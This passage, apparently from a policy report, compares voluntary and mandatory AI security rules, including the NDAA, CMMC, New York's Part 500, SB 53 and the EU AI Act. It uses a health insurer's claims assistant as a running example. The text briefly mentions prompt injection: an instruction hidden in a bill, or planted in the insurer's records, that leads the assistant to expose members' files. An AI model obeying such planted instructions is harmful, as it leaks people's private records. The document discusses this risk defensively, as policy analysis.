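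A voluntary framework can also fit different industries. GAO's 2020 review found that 13 of the 16 infrastructure sectors had taken steps to encourage use of the CSF, for example by writing guidance that linked it to their existing tools. A water utility and a bank could aim for the same outcomes with different controls. A law that required both to use the same control might suit neither, particularly while researchers are still learning how to contain AI agents.

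The third advantage is that companies that run AI systems know which controls break their products and which attacks they face. In their comments on NIST's draft, they pointed out undefined terms and missing advice on agents before anyone had to comply with it. They may be less willing to admit such problems to an agency that could fine them. However, large companies can also use the comment process to argue for rules that suit them.

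### The case against relying on it

The main economic objection to voluntary adoption is that companies do not bear all the harm from security incidents. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Romanosky analysed a database of more than 12,000 incidents. Where costs were known, a typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. A company facing such a loss may sensibly decide against a large security programme, even if its customers would gladly pay for one. Some breaches cost far more, so the typical figure understates the risk to a company such as the insurer, but part of the harm still falls on others.

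Companies with weak security are also less likely to volunteer. The 146 water utilities had asked for help, and the thousands that never asked may have needed it more. Cost is part of the reason, since half of the respondents in the Tenable survey considered the investment a barrier to adopting the CSF. Free templates and technical help would probably help a small clinic more than a safe harbour would, because the clinic may have nobody who can write the programme the law requires.

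Finally, few people check voluntary claims. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers used only public information, so a company with good but secret security would have scored badly. Even so, customers had no public evidence that most of these companies had kept their promise to protect model weights.

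## Making the framework mandatory

A government can make a voluntary framework binding without rewriting it. In May 2017, President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required the head of every federal agency to manage cybersecurity risk with the CSF "or any successor document". The duty carried over to version 2.0 when NIST published it in 2024. The wording probably does not cover the Cyber AI Profile, which supplements the CSF instead of replacing it, so the government would need to issue a separate instruction to require agencies to use it.

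The order also required agencies to report their risks within 90 days. In 2018 the White House budget office found that 71 of 96 agencies had programmes "at risk" or "at high risk". The review came too early to show whether the mandate worked, but it gave the government a result for nearly every agency, which it has never had for private infrastructure. Inspectors general now grade agencies each year on a five-level scale organised by the CSF's functions, though a low grade carries no fine.

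Governments can reach private companies by four main routes.

| Route | Whom it binds | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement (Pentagon contracts) | Companies that want the contracts | Mostly the contractor itself, with some government reviews | Lost contracts; up to triple damages for false claims |
| Sector rules (New York's financial regulator) | Companies with a licence from the regulator | The regulator, after a yearly certification by the company | Fines; in serious cases, the licence |
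| State law (California's SB 53) | Developers of the most advanced models | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| General law (the EU AI Act) | Companies that supply certain AI in the EU | The European Commission or national authorities | For most security duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What Congress ordered from the Pentagon

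The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has two sections on AI security. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy. The policy must address prompt injection, model tampering, data leakage and model extraction, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to review its current practices, including staff use of unauthorised AI, and report to Congress by August 31, 2026.

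U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, drawing on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible. The framework must extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks the security of defence contractors. The Pentagon must then amend its contract rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

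The section covers model weights, source code, training data and development methods as well as the finished system. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a Pentagon contract. The most capable systems face the strictest requirements, which must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The section calls for requirements tailored to the technology and the task, so a vendor selling the Pentagon a simple document scanner should face much lighter ones.

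The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this duty with a January strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They expect Congress may have to press the department to take security seriously.

The section 1512 policy and a progress update on section 1513 were due by June 16, 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that the date for the update had passed. By early December, the Pentagon seemed to have published neither the policy nor the August report, and no contract rule based on section 1513 had appeared. Congress may have received the documents privately, since the act requires the Pentagon to send them only to committees, but contractors cannot comply with a framework they have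 not seen. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself, so the Pentagon could meet every deadline and still leave contractors without a framework for years.

### What CMMC shows about delay and cost

CMMC is the best available evidence of how such a mandate might develop, because section 1513 builds on it and both began with a defence authorisation act. Defence contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information have had to meet NIST's SP 800-171 standard since 2017, but for years the government mostly accepted their own statements that they complied. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* describes a 2022 inspection of ten research contractors, all of which violated the standard.

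The defence contractor MORSECORP shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. In 2021, the company gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the score at −142. The company did not correct its reported score for almost a year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a federal case.

CMMC was meant to check contractors' security instead of taking it on trust. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), Level 1 has 15 requirements and Level 2 has 110. Level 3 adds 24 more for the most critical information. Self-assessment is enough for Level 1. Level 2 contractors with defence-related information would have needed an outside assessor every three years, and government staff would have assessed Level 3 contractors.

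Congress called for the scheme in the act for 2020. The Pentagon simplified its first design after complaints about cost and complexity. The first phase, based on self-assessment, began only on November 10, 2025, and the second, based on outside assessments, was due a year later. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the Pentagon had suspended the second phase and all later milestones. Contractors still have to meet the standard and assess themselves.

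The suspension was mainly about cost, and the official estimates differ greatly.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, all types of assessment | $4,042–$117,768 | The assessment |
| Pentagon, outside assessment of a small company at Level 2 | About $102,000 | Preparation, documents and about $31,000 for the assessor |
| Small Business Administration, with self-assessment | About $388,600 | Total compliance |
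| Small Business Administration, with outside assessment | Up to about $593,800 | Total compliance |

Most of the gap comes from what each agency counts. The Pentagon assumed that companies already had the controls required since 2017, while SBA (2026) included the cost of complying. Even by the SBA's figures, replacing the outside assessment with a self-assessment saves only about a third of the total. The rest is largely the cost of the security itself, which a company can avoid by reporting a false score if nobody checks.

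The shortage of assessors was a more convincing reason for delay. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. The SBA said that more than 120,000 small businesses would have had to comply. If a third of them had needed an outside assessment, each organisation would have had more than 140 to complete a year. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage, and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the scheme.

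The quality of the assessors was also in doubt. Mondaq reports that the Pentagon's inspector general made ten recommendations on how the scheme authorises them, including checking that each organisation meets all 12 requirements before authorising it. Ensuring quality would be harder with AI, because an assessor who can confirm that a company encrypts its disks may not know how to test whether an AI assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a bill.

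More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's review supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many came from contractors with an interest in lower costs. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and has the opposite interest, also favours cutting duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

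For now, the main threat to a careless contractor is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly misleads the government can owe three times the damage. Byte Back (2026) warns that self-assessment scores could become "Exhibit A" in such cases. Freshfields describes steady settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted security terms without making the effort to comply, and expects something similar for AI. The penalty applies only after somebody discovers the false claim, often years later.

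### How New York applies its financial rules to AI

A regulator that already has security rules can apply them to AI without waiting for a new law. Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks, insurers and other licensed companies to run a cybersecurity programme under its Part 500 regulation. In October 2024 it published a letter explaining how those requirements apply to AI, without adding new ones. The letter covers criminals' use of AI, the large amounts of personal data that AI products collect, and dependence on outside suppliers.

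If the health insurer holds a New York licence, Part 500 already covers much of its profile.

| Duty in Part 500 | What it means for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Assess risks every year and after a major change in technology | A new assessment before the assistant gains a tool such as sending letters |
| Limit access to what each user's job requires, and review it yearly | Narrower permissions than all 2 million records |
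| Set security terms for suppliers | Contract terms on access, encryption and incident reports |
| Dispose of personal information that the business no longer needs | Deletion from logs and the search index as well as from the main files |
| Report certain incidents to the DFS within 72 hours | A report if a planted instruction exposes members' files |

The rule on access refers to a user's job, so a careless insurer could read it as covering only staff. The last row also has a gap, because the regulation's definition of an incident may not cover a letter that the assistant sends to the wrong person when no attacker is involved.

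Each April, a company's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must sign a statement that the company materially complied during the previous year, or admit where it did not. This gives senior managers a personal reason to ask for test results. The DFS also imposes fines. In August 2025, Healthplex, a dental benefits company, agreed to pay $2 million after a phishing attack exposed customers' data. The DFS found that Healthplex had no multi-factor authentication on its email, had no proper policy for disposing of old data, and reported the incident late.

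Sector rules fit the insurer well because the regulator knows what insurers do and already inspects them. Their weakness is limited coverage, since the DFS cannot fine a model vendor that has no New York licence and has to rely on the insurer to impose security terms by contract.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates model developers directly. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

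The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by publishing a modest plan and carrying it out. But the law penalizes developers for breaking their plans, which the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 did not.

Its incident rule is also narrow. A developer must report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, within 15 days, but only if the event causes death or bodily injury. The developer would not have to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone, which seems a mistake because a report is most useful before the thief has used the model.

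As of early December 2026, New York's amended RAISE Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office within the DFS will oversee the act.

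Both laws could face challenges in court. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts security duties on two groups. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems, such as those that price health insurance for individuals, must resist attempts to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their safeguards must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered model components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Companies may choose their safeguards, provided these suit the circumstances and the risks.

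Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models with systemic risk. A model is normally included if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model against attack, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

The word "adequate" is vague, but a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must state which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders. The code lists safeguards, such as keeping a register of every copy of the weights and encrypting stored weights. A company may use other methods if they achieve the same objectives. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. OpenAI,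 Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

European standards bodies are writing technical standards for high-risk systems, including one on cybersecurity. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the matching part of the act. The standards are late, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the rules they support.

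| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, for new models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to fine model providers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Article 55, for models already on sale before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Article 15, for listed uses such as insurance pricing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

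The European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. As the US government did with CMMC, the EU set a compliance date before the people who would define or check compliance were ready, and then moved the date.

### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would set up evaluations of advanced models and let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still have to follow SB 53.

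### The case against a mandate, and for one

Opponents argue that fixed rules go out of date, and CMMC supports their argument. NIST replaced Revision 2 of SP 800-171 in May 2024, yet the Pentagon still enforces Revision 2. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 200-fold over the three years that a CMMC certificate would last. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has said that the scheme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

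Small companies also pay more in proportion to their size. A bill of $593,800 is about 12% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 million, and about 0.1% for one that earns $500 million. Some of this cost is avoidable. CSIS found that large contractors often demand Level 2 from small suppliers who have no sensitive information, in case they receive some later. Grants or loans would help with the rest, and Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs.

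Exempting small companies altogether would be riskier. A claims-processing firm with 15 employees can hold a million medical records, and its small staff would not make those records less valuable to a thief. A threshold based on the number and sensitivity of records would reflect the risk better than one based on the number of employees.

The complaint that companies aim for the minimum is partly true, but it is a better reason to set a higher minimum than to have none. The ten contractors that failed their 2022 inspection had not reached the minimum. A company that already does more than the rules require has little reason to cut back, unless meeting the rules also protects it from lawsuits, as it does under a safe harbour.

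The main argument for a mandate is that companies do not pay for the harm to others. In the insurer's earlier calculation, counting members' losses as well as its own raised the best additional spending from $532,000 to $794,000. The extra $262,000 would reduce the total expected cost, including harm to members, from about $1,797,000 to $1,689,000.

A rule that made the insurer spend the right amount would therefore be worth about $109,000, before the cost of proving compliance. The Pentagon estimates that an outside assessment costs $102,000 every three years, or $34,000 a year. If the insurer's figures also covered one year and its assessment cost about the same, the mandate would be worthwhile, but it would not be if proving compliance cost $150,000 a year. The calculation uses invented losses, but it shows why the cost of checking compliance deserves as much attention as the rule.

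Direct evidence that mandates reduce harm is scarce. The best comes from laws with a simpler requirement, that companies tell people when their data leaks. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared US states before and after they passed such laws and found that identity theft from breaches fell by about 6% on average. The laws did not specify any security controls, but they made breaches more costly to companies and gave customers a chance to protect themselves.

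Mandates can also make protection more consistent. Without them, a member's privacy depends on how careful her insurer is. State and sector rules provide this consistency only in part, since companies licensed in New York are subject to Part 500 while those elsewhere may face weaker duties.

### Binding outcomes with flexible methods

One compromise is to require outcomes and let companies choose how to achieve them. Article 15 and much of Part 500 already work this way, and the CSF's outcomes would suit this approach. However, such rules may be too vague. If a rule requires only "appropriate" permissions, the insurer may think that access to 2 million records qualifies and discover its mistake only after a breach.

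The solution is for regulators to specify the evidence they require. For example, a regulator could require that an AI agent be unable to open records outside its current task, and ask for a dated test, repeated after every change of model or tool. The insurer could pass with task tokens, separate databases or a method not yet invented. NIST's control overlays, once finished, could list methods that a regulator accepts without further justification, which would help small companies that cannot design their own.

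A few methods are settled enough to require by name. Part 500 requires multi-factor authentication, and the Healthplex case suggests why. Prompt injection filters are a poor candidate because researchers have broken most of those they tested, and a law requiring them could use up money that would do more good elsewhere.

Self-assessment alone has failed too often to be relied on for sensitive data, but there are too few assessors to check every company. Regulators could require outside assessment only for companies that hold the most sensitive records or the most capable models, and inspect a random sample of the rest. If the penalty for a false statement were large enough, even a 5% chance of inspection each year would make lying not worth the risk for most companies.

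### Which duties bind the insurer and its vendor

Suppose the insurer has a New York licence and only US members, while its vendor is a large developer that also sells its models in Europe and to the Pentagon.

| Rule | The insurer | The vendor |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA's security rule | Bound | Bound while it handles members' records for the insurer |
| Part 500 | Bound | Bound only by the terms in the insurer's contract |
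| SB 53 | Not bound | Bound |
| RAISE Act | Not bound | Bound from January 1, 2027 |
| Section 1513 | Not bound | Bound once the Pentagon changes its contract rules, for the AI it sells to the Pentagon |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Not bound | Bound if its model has systemic risk |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not bound | Bound from December 2027 if it also supplies a system for a listed high-risk use |

HIPAA is the only rule here that directly binds both companies in handling the same records. It requires each to analyse its risks, control access and keep audit logs. Before the insurer sends the vendor any prompt containing a member's details, it also needs a contract in which the vendor accepts these duties.

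The newer AI laws mostly concern the vendor, and their security rules focus on its model. They may help the insurer indirectly, since a developer that protects its weights for the Pentagon or the Commission will probably use much of the same protection for other customers. But they don't give the insurer a right to an earlier model version, which it has to negotiate with its vendor, or limit which files its assistant can open. HIPAA and Part 500 already make the insurer responsible for limiting that access, so it should narrow the assistant's permissions before its chief executive has to sign the next April certification.
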